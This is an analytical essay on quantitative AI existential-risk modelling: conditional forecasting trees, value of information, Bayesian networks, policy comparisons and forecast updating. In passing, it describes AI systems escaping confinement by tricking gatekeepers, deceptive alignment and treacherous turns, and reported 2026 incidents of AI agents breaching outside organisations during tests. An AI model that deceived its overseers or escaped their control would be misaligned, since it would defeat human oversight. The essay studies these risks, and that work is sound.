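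People think in different basic concepts, which Molly calls primitives. For example, Arjun and Bernice may both want to know whether governments would respond well to an AI cyberattack and whether they would respond well to an AI-made pathogen. Arjun thinks both answers depend on whether institutions are competent, so once he knows one, the other tells him little. Bernice thinks they depend on different agencies, so she needs both. Each question alone could have the same value of information (VOI) for Arjun and Bernice, so a researcher who asked about the questions separately would miss this difference.

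Forecasters can interpret a node differently even when they are given identical wording. Rosenberg and colleagues consider the question of whether an AI will resist being shut down. A worried forecaster may picture a system defying a powerful government, while a sceptic may picture a trivial incident that technically counts.

Molly therefore suggests that people make forecasts on each other's trees instead of all using a researcher's tree. This would have suited Nate Soares, who replaced most of Carlsmith's premises with his own. But it takes more work, and somebody still has to translate between the trees.

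The suggested scoring method is flawed because it doesn't distinguish learning about the world from correcting a careless first guess. Molly uses the same measure of information as the Institute but doesn't require a person's numbers to be consistent, on the grounds that a question must be informative if thinking about it changes their mind. Suppose someone starts at 10%, considers a question, and decides that the risk is 13% whatever the answer. They would learn nothing from the answer, but the formula gives the question 1.4% of the maximum, more than the sceptics' best 2030 question received.

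The only test Molly reports is a small session at a forecasting event in 2023. Half the participants wrote intermediate questions, such as what share of married couples will be same-sex in 2050, and the other half rated them. On average, the raters scored questions from a specially trained version of GPT-3.5 higher than the human-written ones.

### Why the size of the risk still matters

A funder can't work out how much to spend from a list of cruxes. Suppose one grant would cut the existential risk from AI by a tenth, and another of the same size would cut the existential risk from pandemics by 0.05 percentage points (both figures are invented). The AI grant is better if the risk from AI is above 0.5%. It is 40 times better at the concerned group's estimate of 20%, while the pandemic grant is about four times better at the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%.

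One sceptic in the collaboration wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should produce the same policy response as a 25% chance. That is right in the grant example, because both figures are above the 0.5% threshold. The funder still has to know which side of the threshold the risk is on, but a rough estimate may be enough. Carlsmith's range of about 1% to 40% is very wide, yet the AI grant is the better choice anywhere within it.

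Finding cruxes also depends on the final probability, because the formulas for VOI and VOD both use it. A forecaster who doubts their own estimate of the risk therefore has some reason to doubt their ranking of questions, though the ranking is less sensitive to error than the estimate. If the forecaster's low estimates are all too low by a factor of ten, both when each event happens and when it doesn't, the order of the questions barely changes. An error that affects some questions more than others would change the order.

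### Lohn's alternative to probability

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues that a single probability hides how much of an answer is ignorance. He imagines a die with a star on one side, two blank sides, and three sides that nobody has seen. The evidence supports a star on one side in six, which Lohn calls the Belief. Up to four sides could have a star, so the Plausibility is four in six. Someone who goes only by the three visible sides would put the probability at one in three.

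For AI risk, Lohn splits an expert's view into certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I), which add up to 1. Then

Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I

Probability = C / (C + N)

He applies this to the camps' starting forecasts of 0.1% and 25%. Nobody asked the participants for these details, so the numbers only illustrate what they might have meant.

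| | C | N | I | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 50% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% | 99.85% |

The probabilities differ by a factor of 250, but the Belief is the same. In this case the camps would agree on the evidence for a catastrophe and disagree about the evidence against it and how much remains unknown. Given their arguments, Lohn thinks the real camps probably differ in Belief too.

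The gap between the sceptics and the concerned depends heavily on how the calculation treats ignorance. Lohn's formula for probability leaves it out. Dividing it equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe instead gives, from the same figures, probabilities of 25% for the sceptics and 50% for the concerned, which reduces the gap from 250-fold to twofold.

Combining experts' views is also difficult. In Lohn's example, two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If each expert assigns the remainder to ignorance, their combined Belief in a catastrophe is 32%. If each assigns it to there being no catastrophe, the combined Belief is 3% or 4.2%, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst uses. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give varied and strange results, and that Belief and Plausibility are still attempts to quantify the unknowable.

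He still wants policymakers to ask for probabilities, but also to ask separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and against one. In the adversarial collaboration, those questions might have shown whether the sceptics had strong reasons to expect safety or just saw no good reason to expect disaster. They are less useful for applying a threshold. For both camps, 1% lies between Belief and Plausibility, so an official who would act on a 1% risk still has to decide how to treat the ignorance.

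### The oil platform precedent

Martin and colleagues cite the dispute over Santa Barbara's oil platforms as a precedent for their Analytica model. That dispute ended with 20 of 22 organisations agreeing on a plan. The model used there was called Rigs-to-Reefs, after the practice of leaving part of an old platform in the sea as an artificial reef.

The organisations agreed on an action, which doesn't require agreeing on every number, because one plan can be best under many assumptions, just as the AI grant is best at any risk above 0.5%. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to forecast and find cruxes, not to choose a policy together, so the fact that the two camps didn't converge on a probability doesn't show that they couldn't agree on what to do.

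But AI policies are harder to compare than plans for a platform. Engineers can estimate the cost of removing a platform and biologists can survey the animals living on it, whereas the benefit of an AI policy depends on the steps the camps dispute. If international agreements paused AI development for at least six months, the median concerned participant would put the risk at 9% instead of 25%, while the median sceptic would put it at 0.09% instead of 0.10%. Part of the concerned group's change may reflect what a pause would reveal about governments rather than the effect of the pause itself. A sceptic has little reason to accept a costly pause that reduces the risk by only 0.01 percentage points.

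The Santa Barbara agreement is also a single success, and without a comparison nobody can tell whether the organisations would have agreed anyway. A more direct test for AI would give sceptics and concerned participants the same short list of policies, with their costs, and ask which policies both groups could accept.

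## Policies and research programmes as decision nodes

Comparing AI policies requires estimating what each would change and what it would cost. An influence diagram represents the changes with the arrows out of a decision node and the costs in the value node.

In the invented network with a misaligned system (M), a warning (W) and a catastrophe (C), adding a decision about whether to buy better monitoring expands the table for W from two rows to four.

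| System | Better monitoring | Probability of a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned | no | 0.5 |
| Misaligned | yes | 0.9 |
| Aligned | no | 0.1 |
| Aligned | yes | 0.1 |

The other probability tables stay the same. The developer doesn't know whether the system is misaligned, so no arrow runs from M to the decision, and buying monitoring is not evidence for or against misalignment.

The value node has arrows from the catastrophe and decision nodes. If a catastrophe is again a loss of 100 units and monitoring a loss of 1, monitoring lowers the expected loss from 4 to 2.4 + 1 = 3.4, so the developer should use it. This holds even if the 20% chance of misalignment is somewhat too high. If the system is misaligned, monitoring cuts the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 12%, which lowers the expected loss by 8 units, so monitoring is worthwhile whenever the chance of misalignment is above one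 in eight.

### What it is worth to know first

Suppose the developer could find out whether the system is misaligned before deciding. They would buy monitoring only for a misaligned system, and the expected loss would be

0.2 × (0.12 × 100 + 1) = 2.6

That is 0.8 less than 3.4, so finding out is worth up to 0.8 units to the developer. Decision analysts call this the value of information (VOI). It measures how much an answer would improve a choice, so it is zero if the person would do the same thing whatever the answer. The conditional-tree studies instead use VOI to mean how far an answer would move a forecast.

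| Price of monitoring | Expected loss without knowing M | Expected loss knowing M | Value of knowing M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| 1.6 | 4 | 2.72 | 1.28 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

If monitoring is free, the developer will use it whatever the value of M. At a price of 8, it isn't worth buying even for a system known to be misaligned. Knowing M is most valuable at a price of 1.6, where the developer would otherwise be indifferent between buying monitoring and going without it. By the forecasters' measure, learning M would remove 35% to 40% of the uncertainty about a catastrophe at any of these prices.

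The value of knowing M also depends on the developer's other options. If the developer could withdraw the system at a loss of 10 units, they would do so on learning it was misaligned, and the expected loss would fall to 2. Knowing M would then be worth 1.4 instead of 0.8.

In practice the developer would have to rely on a test. The alignment test in the earlier example catches 80% of misaligned systems and fails 10% of aligned ones. A developer who uses monitoring only after a failed test has an expected loss of 2.96, so the test is worth 0.44, a little over half the value of knowing for certain whether the system is aligned.

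Timing matters too. An answer that arrives in 2070, however informative, has no value for a choice that someone has to make this decade.

### Interventions in ASI-PATH

Barrett and Baum included five interventions in their fault tree, drawing mostly on a survey of proposals by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy.

| Intervention | What it involves | Where it acts in the tree | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
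| Review boards | Stopping, defunding or redirecting risky projects | Each way of building a seed AI; the creation of an ASI without containment | Boards may misjudge a project's risk, and may not reach secret or foreign ones |
| Encouraging safety research | Funding, open-source platforms, norms of responsibility | All 30 ways that attempts at safe goals can fail | Someone has to know which research reduces the risk; informal encouragement may lack clout |
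| Enhancing humans | Brain-computer interfaces or mind uploading, so that people keep up with AI | The three kinds of slow takeoff | The technology may come too late, and enhanced people might build an unsafe ASI |
| Confinement | Limits built into the AI, such as only letting it answer questions | The ASI's escape | The AI may trick its gatekeepers or find a channel its designers missed |
| AI enforcement | Using some AI systems to stop others from gaining a decisive advantage | The ASI's escape | The enforcers must be able and motivated to do it |

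The review boards have a precedent in the dispute over laboratory-made influenza. The US Department of Health and Human Services reviews risky biomedical research to help decide whether to fund it and what safety procedures to require.

Barrett and Baum drew a separate arrow from the review boards to each kind of seed AI, because the boards' effect may differ between kinds. A board could probably find a project to copy part of the human brain, because the project might need a large dedicated team. It would have more trouble with an AI that emerged from a network people already depend on, such as the internet.

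The tree also shows how an intervention can reduce the overall risk by less than it reduces the risk on one branch. Enhancing humans would help only in a slow takeoff, since a fast one would leave even enhanced people behind. Suppose the limits on fast and slow takeoffs each have an independent 40% chance of failing, so the overall chance that at least one fails is 64%. If enhancement halved the chance for slow takeoffs to 20%, the overall chance would fall only to 52%.

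The effect of safety research depends on the gates that Barrett and Baum labelled "AND/OR?". In the earlier example, each of five safety measures has a 50% chance of failing. If one working measure is enough, a research programme that halved that chance for all five would cut the chance of unsafe goals by 3 percentage points, from 3% to almost zero. If all five have to work, the same programme would cut it by 21 points, from 97% to 76%. Barrett and Baum named the combination of measures needed for safe goals as a key uncertainty, and in this example it changes the programme's benefit sevenfold.

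ASI-PATH has no value node, and Barrett and Baum estimated neither the interventions' effects nor their costs. A reader could use the tree to check whether a proposal acts on a step that matters, but would need numbers to choose between two such proposals.

### Research programmes in the MTAIR map

Davidmanheim hoped the MTAIR map would help with planning and decisions. The map's closest thing to a policy choice is in the modules on safety research, where funding affects how soon a programme produces results.

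The team worked out one programme in most detail, iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). In this scheme, a person works with several copies of an AI, a new AI learns to do what the whole team does, and the cycle repeats. In the map, IDA succeeds only if all of the following are true:

- Researchers finish it before someone builds unaligned high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).
- It can compete with other ways of building HLMI, which means that training isn't prohibitively expensive, the system runs efficiently, and its abilities have no low ceiling.
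- Any system that does as well as possible on the training objective is at least trying to do what its overseers want.

Funding affects the first condition, and so does a "fire alarm", a sign that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is close. Such a sign might bring more people and money into safety research in the last years before HLMI.

As an invented example, suppose that IDA needs 20 more years of research, and that HLMI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 40. The research has a 50% chance of finishing first. A grant that shortens the research to 15 years raises this chance to 62.5%. But if the other two conditions have independent probabilities of 40% and 50%, the chance that IDA succeeds rises only from 10% to 12.5%.

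The team struggled to get even this far with other programmes. It was unsure, for example, what success at IDA would achieve. IDA mainly aims to find the right training objective, which doesn't rule out deceptive alignment, and the team didn't know how to fit a partial solution into the map. It also didn't know how to count a failed programme that produced useful ideas, some of which might help people build more powerful AI instead of safer AI.

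The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's work on the theory of highly reliable agents was even harder to map, because people disagreed about what the dispute over its value was. The team wrote up three possible versions and asked for comments, but the comments didn't settle which was right. The map therefore uses simple nodes for whether the research is possible, how difficult it is, and whether it will finish in time.

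Transparency research, which studies what goes on inside a trained model, didn't fit the map's structure, because the map gives each programme its own path to success and transparency research could contribute to several. It could expose a dangerous system early enough for developers to try again, or let an overseer correct how a system reached an answer as well as the answer itself. It could also make matters worse if the remaining flaws became harder to find. The team included it only in the module on learned optimisation, as a way to detect or prevent deception.

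To show researchers what information was needed, the team described an imaginary programme with a 10% chance of producing a usable method within 20 years, or 30% with more resources. A funder needs both probabilities to make a decision. If success would halve the chance of misalignment in the M-W-C network, the expected loss is 3.8 units without the extra resources and 3.4 with them, so the extra resources are worth up to 0.4 units.

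One researcher replied with a description of a real programme on the safety of AI that works like the human brain, but gave no probabilities. The programme could acceptably end either with a design whose goals people could set reliably or with the finding that no such design exists, which would be a reason to discourage building brain-like AI. On a map with a single node for the programme's success, the second result would count as a failure, even though it could be very valuable to someone deciding what kind of AI to build.

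### A liability law in an extracted network

Meyer presents the AMTAIR software as a way to evaluate policies. In the thesis chapter *Discussion*, Meyer suggests using it to compare limits on computing power, liability rules and international agreements, but gives no results for any of them.

Suppose, for example, that a liability law lowers the chance of strong incentives from Carlsmith's 80% to 60%, and that the AI has a 50% chance of being deceptive with or without the law. With the deployment table from the network extracted from his report, the chance that someone deploys a possibly misaligned system falls from 75% to 67.5%.

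This calculation takes seconds once the network exists. But a language model filled in that table, and the law's effect on incentives is invented. An economist might be able to estimate that effect, but software couldn't extract it from Carlsmith's report because the report doesn't include it.

### Networks that trigger a pause or an audit

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to judge when a risk has become intolerable. The paper is about people using AI to do harm, with phishing as its example, so the network doesn't cover AI systems that pursue their own goals.

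Many AI companies already have thresholds for cyberattacks, but most concern what an AI can do. The AI company Magic, for example, has a threshold for models that make it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find unknown software flaws or break critical infrastructure. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that such thresholds use capability as a stand-in for the likelihood and severity of harm. The same capability may be manageable or intolerable depending on how good the defences are.

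Jackson and colleagues would include attackers' behaviour and people's defences as nodes, along with the AI's capabilities. The node for growth in phishing, for instance, might depend on how easily criminals can get suitable AI tools and how well filters work. A final risk node could have the states low, medium, high and intolerable. Users could change one node at a time to see which defence would reduce the risk most, or which advance in AI would raise it most. If the probability of intolerable risk passed a set limit, the developer would have to take a step such as pausing deployment or submitting to an audit.

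A good limit depends on how much the response costs and how much it helps. In the M-W-C network, the developer should buy monitoring when the chance of misalignment is above 12.5%. If monitoring cost twice as much, the limit would be 25%, even though the danger would be the same. A network that calculates only the risk can't provide that limit. Jackson and colleagues accept that deciding what is intolerable is a problem for society rather than statistics.

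*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) comes closer to using a value node. It argues that thresholds for misuse should be based on expected harm, and its models separate the harm that AI adds from the harm that would happen anyway.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that counting only the harm each new system adds could let total risk rise unnoticed if the baseline moves. Suppose a rule allows each new system to add up to one percentage point of risk over the systems already in use. Eight systems that each add half a point would all pass, but together they would add four points.

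### When a policy changes more than one thing

The monitoring example assumes that monitoring affects only the chance of a warning. But a developer who feels protected by better monitoring might deploy riskier systems. If this raised the chance of misalignment from 20% to 25%, the expected loss with monitoring would be 4, which would cancel the entire benefit. A modeller who thought of this effect could represent it with an arrow from the decision to M.

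Other people's responses are harder to model because people also respond to each other. A review board might drive projects abroad, other countries might set up their own boards, and the projects might then go underground. Bayesian networks can't contain such loops, so *Discussion* suggests combining them with other methods, such as simulations of many interacting agents. Jackson and colleagues note the same limitation in their workshop paper.

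Side effects can also reverse a decision. If responding to a warning, true or false, adds 5 units of loss, the expected loss is 4.9 without monitoring and 4.7 with it. If monitoring also doubles the rate of false alarms, the expected loss with monitoring rises to 5.1, and the developer shouldn't adopt it.

Policies can overlap as well. Suppose the developer could also pay 1 unit for research that halves the chance of misalignment.

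| Choice | Risk of catastrophe | Cost of policies | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4% | 0 | 4 |
| Monitoring only | 2.4% | 1 | 3.4 |
| Research only | 2% | 1 | 3 |
| Both | 1.2% | 2 | 3.2 |

Each policy is worth funding alone, but funding both is worse than funding only the research, because the research leaves fewer misaligned systems for monitoring to catch. A government that evaluated each policy separately would fund both. Checking every combination is easy with two policies but gets much harder as the number of policies grows.

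### Guessed effects and disputed values

Nobody has measured how much most of these policies would change the risk of existential catastrophe. *Discussion* argues, in response to worries about false precision, that a decision often requires only a rough value. In the monitoring example, monitoring is worth its price if it raises the chance of a warning from 0.5 to anything above 0.75. A developer who expects monitoring to raise the chance to between 0.8 and 0.95 can go ahead. One who thinks any value from 0.6 to 0.9 is equally likely has an average estimate of 0.75, exactly the break-even point, and should probably pay for a trial first.

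Forecasters can supply some of these guesses. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, ran a workshop that began with four possible states of the world in 2030. Experts and professional forecasters then made forecasts to help identify the policies that would most reduce the risk from misaligned AI. But forecasters have little evidence about policies without precedent, whether they estimate the effect on one node or on the final risk.

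People may also agree on every probability and still choose differently. Monitoring is worth buying only if a catastrophe causes a loss of more than 62.5 units. A company that can lose at most 50 units before going bankrupt has an expected loss of 2 without monitoring and 2.2 with it, so it would not buy monitoring, even though everyone else would be better off if it did. Jackson and colleagues raise a related problem with cyber risks, which companies and governments control but other people bear, often without having agreed to them.

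Barrett and Baum left open how much future generations matter and whether a superintelligence could have moral value. They noted that the answers affect how people should judge a particular AI, but not the structure of the tree. In an influence diagram, those answers belong in the value node, as do the benefits of AI, which Barrett and Baum thought could include help with other global catastrophic risks. A policy that delays advanced AI would also delay those benefits.

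The value node can also dominate the rest of the diagram. If someone values the loss of all future generations at a million units instead of 100, a policy whose drawbacks amount to 1 unit is worth adopting if it lowers the risk by more than one in a million. No expert can reliably tell a policy that lowers the risk by two in a million from one that raises it by the same amount.

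## Testing a model and updating it on new evidence

Nobody can check the last node of an AI risk model against past outcomes, as engineers check flood models against flood records. Extinction would leave no one to score the forecast, and survival would provide only one case, which is weak evidence. In the conditional-trees study, survival would favour the superforecasters' 0.25% risk of extinction over the experts' 16.8% by 99.75 to 83.2, a factor of only 1.2.

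In their September 2026 paper on the workshop of 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues write that nobody can show a risk model is valid without outcomes to compare it with, but people build these models to avoid those outcomes. The participants didn't resolve this dilemma, though they suggested several partial checks.

### Checking the numbers against each other

A set of probabilities can contradict itself whatever happens in the world, so this is something anyone can test now. In May 2026, the play-money prices in Manifold's *Conditional on the following events*, a set of questions about extinction from AI, included these:

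| Event | Extinction if it happens | Extinction if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Developers shut down a power-seeking AI before 2050 | 45% | 13% |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years to 2030 | 13% | 5% |

The overall probability of extinction is a weighted average of the two figures in each row, so it must lie between them. That makes it at least 13% by the first row and at most 13% by the second. Both rows can be right only if the probability is exactly 13%, which would require certainty that developers will never shut down such a system and that revenue will keep doubling. Very few people had traded, so the prices are weak evidence of general opinion, but an analyst can apply the same test to an expert's answers.

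Workshop participants also suggested checking whether a model's results are stable. One method uses Shapley values, which divide a result among its inputs by averaging each input's effect over every order in which a modeller could add them. If the inputs keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the numbers, the model is at least internally coherent. The earlier ranking of Carlsmith's premises does fairly well on a simpler version of this test, in which dropping the highest and lowest answers swaps only premises 1 and 2. But a coherent, stable model can still omit the route by which a catastrophe would happen.

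### Testing one node at a time

Jackson and colleagues see more promise in experiments on single parts of a model. In an uplift study, for example, novices attempt a hacking challenge with or without help from an AI. The modeller compares the results with the model's estimate before adding the results to the model.

Such trials have to be large. Suppose a model assumes that AI raises novices' success rate from 20% to 40%, an increase of 20 percentage points. In a trial with 50 people in each group, 10 succeed without AI and 14 with it, an increase of 8 points. The 95% range for the true increase runs from about −9 to +25 points, so the model could still be right. With 500 people in each group and the same success rates, the range would be about 3 to 13 points, and the modeller would have to lower the estimate.

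Nobody can test the last steps before extinction, but forecasters can be scored on earlier events. The experts in the conditional-trees study gave a 66% chance that by 2030 an inquiry, an expert panel or a leading lab would report that an AI had behaved deceptively, while the superforecasters gave 32%. Whether or not this happens, the outcome will favour one group over the other by a factor of about two, which is more than survival to 2100 would. The group that does better will have shown that it understands AI developers and their systems, though not necessarily that it is right about extinction.

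McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying the participants again as the questions resolve, to see whether their estimates of extinction risk change as they predicted. This would test how well people predict changes in their own views. Testing whether the method produces accurate forecasts requires topics whose final outcomes are known soon, such as baseball games, on which the Forecasting Research Institute has also tried conditional trees. The evidence on long-range forecasts is limited and mixed. McCaslin and colleagues cite a study in which experts forecasting 25 years ahead did better than simple extrapolation on at least some types of question, although they were much less accurate than when forecasting two years ahead or less.

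### Agreement between models

Weather forecasters combine several models by giving more weight to those with better records. Models of existential risk have no such record, so any weights would depend on judgment. The workshop's participants still largely agreed that the field needs several models. If models with different assumptions give similar answers, people can be more confident in the result, and if the answers differ, modellers can look for the assumption responsible. Even if two models' estimates of the expected damage differ tenfold, both might rank the same policy first, and a government may need only that ranking.

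Agreement between models means little if they share their main assumptions. The Analytica model, Bates's survey and AMTAIR's main test all took their steps from Carlsmith's report, so none of them can confirm that he chose the right steps.

Jackson and colleagues compare two current approaches. SaferAI's cyberattack models use the scenario-based approach, and the network for setting risk thresholds uses the other.

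| | Scenario-based estimation | Bayesian network for thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A particular attacker, target and method | The factors that together determine whether a risk is tolerable |
| Main result | A range for the expected annual damage | The probability that the risk passes a set limit |
| Typical use | Finding the stage of an attack where a defence would help most | Deciding when to pause deployment or require an audit |
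| Main weakness | Omitted scenarios make the total too low | Large probability tables, and no feedback loops |

An estimate that is too low can still help someone choose between defences, but it is a poor basis for declaring a system safe, which requires an upper limit on the risk.

Adding detail doesn't always make a model better. A model with five uncertain inputs has 10 pairs of inputs that might be correlated, and a model with ten inputs has 45. Most modellers assume no correlations, even though an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection. Several participants doubted that the available data could justify very detailed models.

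### Bands instead of single probabilities

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) respond to the lack of data by making less precise claims. The 1975 reactor study used probabilistic risk assessment, but the method is harder to apply to AI. Engineers can't easily divide a neural network into components like pumps and valves, and an advanced AI may fail in ways its designers never considered. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

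Each likelihood or severity band in the framework can span an order of magnitude. The analysis suggests what to test, and assessors use the test results to correct the analysis. For example, assessors might list the ways an AI could reach private data, and testers would find out which ones work.

Bands can give a wider range of risk than a simulation. Suppose a harm requires two steps. The first has a probability between 1% and 10%, and so does the second if the first has happened. Multiplying the ends of the bands gives a risk between 0.01% and 1%. A simulation that draws each probability independently, and evenly on a logarithmic scale, puts 90% of its results between about 0.02% and 0.5%. That range is narrower only because the modeller has assumed how likely each value is and that the two probabilities are unrelated. A modeller who uses bands can avoid those assumptions, but the result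 soon becomes too wide to help with a decision. With six such steps, the highest possible risk would be a million times the lowest.

### Keeping a record of assumptions

The workshop's participants thought tracking a model's assumptions would be easier than validating the model. For each number, the model's maintainers would record what it assumes, the evidence for it and their confidence in it. In the M-W-C network, the 50% chance of a warning from a misaligned system might assume that the system can't tell when people are monitoring it. If a test shows that it can, the developer would know to revise that number.

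Most participants wanted models to be updated after such events, not only on a fixed schedule. A much more capable AI or a new kind of attack would also prompt an update. Participants worried, though, that there were too few people and too little money to keep models current.

Some of the evidence will also get harder to collect. SaferAI's models need a baseline of attacks carried out without AI, which Jackson and colleagues expect to disappear as attackers come to use AI routinely. Trials with recruited participants may then be the only way to measure the difference AI makes.

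It also matters who does this work. Participants thought an organisation that sells services to AI developers should not later audit them. Some favoured a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which combines the results of independent models, but they noted that the Panel's need for consensus has exposed it to political pressure.

### Deep learning revenue by 2030

Two of the conditional-tree questions show what updating involves in practice. One is about whether revenue from deep learning, the technique behind current AI systems, will at least double over each two-year period between 2023 and 2030. For a yes answer, at least one of four market research firms has to report that it did. Revenue would have to grow about 41% a year, or elevenfold over the seven years.

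One of the four firms, Grand View Research, expected slower growth. Its *Deep Learning Market Size, Share, & Trends Analysis Report* forecast that revenue would grow 33.5% a year, or 1.8-fold every two years, and reach $527 billion in 2030. Those figures imply revenue of about $70 billion in 2023.

Sales in 2026 are far ahead of that path. The chip maker Nvidia took in $89 billion from data centres in the quarter to July 2026, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (August 2026). That is more than Grand View's figures imply for the whole market in all of 2023, although some of those chips are used for other work. The Business Times reported in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (August 2026) that OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year.

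This makes a yes more likely but can't settle the question, because a single slow two-year period before 2030 would make the answer no, and the research firms decide which sales count as deep learning. In August 2025, the 29 forecasters on Metaculus' *Between 2023 and 2030, will revenue from deep learning double every two years?* (2024) put the chance of a yes at 40%. Metaculus plans to settle the question in July 2030.

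A forecaster can still update on partial evidence by changing the weights on the two possible answers:

new P(U) = new P(c) × P(U | c) + new P(not c) × P(U | not c)

Here U is extinction and c is a yes. On average, the experts gave a yes a 17% chance and said it would multiply their 16.8% risk by 1.2. For someone with those average views, the risk is 20.2% after a yes and 16.1% after a no. If the sales of 2026 persuade them that a yes now has a 60% chance, their new estimate is

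0.6 × 20.2% + 0.4 × 16.1% ≈ 18.5%

A large change in the indicator moves the final estimate by less than two percentage points. The formula assumes that the sales figures affect the estimate only by making a yes more likely. If they are also evidence that companies are rushing, the forecaster has to revise the 20.2% and the 16.1% as well.

### Shutting down a power-seeking AI by 2050

The other question resolves as yes if developers try to disable or destroy an AI that cost them at least $5 million, after it has shown one of several kinds of power-seeking behaviour. These include hacking on its own initiative and getting around its developers' attempts to restrain it.

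*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes how AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems in July 2026, and how OpenAI moved to contain them. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three organisations during tests.

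These incidents come close to meeting the criteria, but a judge would have to decide whether the agents attacked outside systems on their own initiative, since they were taking part in tests of hacking ability. The judge would also have to decide whether stopping a group of agents counts as disabling an AI system if the developer keeps using the underlying model.

Nobody appears to have ruled on the question, which was still open on Manifold in May 2026, before these incidents became public. In October 2024, the 12 forecasters on Metaculus' version of the question, *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down…?*, put the probability of yes at 70%.

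If someone ruled that the answer was yes, the experts' average factor of 1.4 would raise their estimate of the risk from 16.8% to about 24%, and the superforecasters' factor of 2.4 would raise theirs from 0.25% to 0.6%. But both groups gave those factors for a yes at any time before 2050. The experts put the chance of a yes by then at 54%. If that chance were spread evenly over the years, there would be only about a 7% chance of a yes by the end of 2026. A yes this early should probably also change their views about the pace of AI.

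The incidents may matter more to sceptics than the revenue does. The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration found that questions about demonstrations of harmful power-seeking were among the most informative for sceptics, while AI's near-term economic effects did not seem to be a strong crux for either camp.

### Estimates that have aged

In 2021, Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that building APS systems would be possible and affordable by 2070. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that GPT-4, released in 2023, could complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 3.5 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put the figure for the best system at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. Tasks this long require the kind of planning that Carlsmith had in mind, and 44 years remain, so 65%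 now looks too low. It need not be 100%, because an APS system must also outperform the best humans at tasks that confer real power, and must understand what power would let it do.

Other parts of the older models have aged in different ways:

- The MTAIR team's outside-view formula counts only the years without high-level machine intelligence. With the team's example settings, it gives a 0.88% chance of its arrival in 2026, slightly less than the 0.91% for 2022, whatever researchers have achieved in between.
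- The question about aligned AGI defines AGI partly by scores on two tests. Its authors noted for comparison that the largest GPT-3 model got 44% on one, and that AlphaCode got about 10% on the other in 2022. As AI systems approach perfect scores on such tests, the answer comes to depend almost entirely on the alignment criteria.
- In 2017, Baum and colleagues gave little weight to Bostrom's treacherous turn, partly because no AI of the time could deceive people in elaborate ways. That reason is weaker now. But when developers catch a system misbehaving, that also fits Goertzel's prediction that an AI would reveal its bad values early. Successful deceptions would be missing from the record, so the known cases can't show which man was right.

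### When evidence for one premise lowers another

Evidence that APS systems are arriving early should change Carlsmith's other probabilities as well as his first premise. He estimated each of them assuming only that APS systems become feasible at some time before 2070, so each averages over early and late arrival. Raising the first premise to 100% and keeping the other numbers gives a risk of 7.9%, but this doesn't account for how early arrival changes those averages.

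Suppose, with invented numbers, that early and late arrival each have a 32.5% chance, which makes up Carlsmith's 65%. If APS systems arrive early, the other five premises have a 4% chance of all being true, perhaps because the first systems are clumsy and people learn from their failures. If they arrive late, the chance is 11.8%. The total risk is

0.325 × 0.04 + 0.325 × 0.118 ≈ 5.1%

the same as Carlsmith's. Learning that APS systems have arrived early makes the first premise certain but lowers the total to 4%. If early arrival is the more dangerous case, because researchers have had less time to work on alignment, swapping the 4% and the 11.8% raises the total to 11.8% instead.

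Even within one premise, an incident can make one part more likely and another less likely. Carlsmith's third premise requires that aligned systems be much harder to build than misaligned ones, and that the misaligned ones look attractive enough to deploy anyway. Suppose the first part has a 60% chance and the second, given the first, has a two-thirds chance, so the premise has a 40% chance. A serious incident might raise the first to 75% but make developers so cautious that the second falls to 45%. The probability of the whole premise would then fall to about 34%, even though the incident was evidence that alignment is hard.
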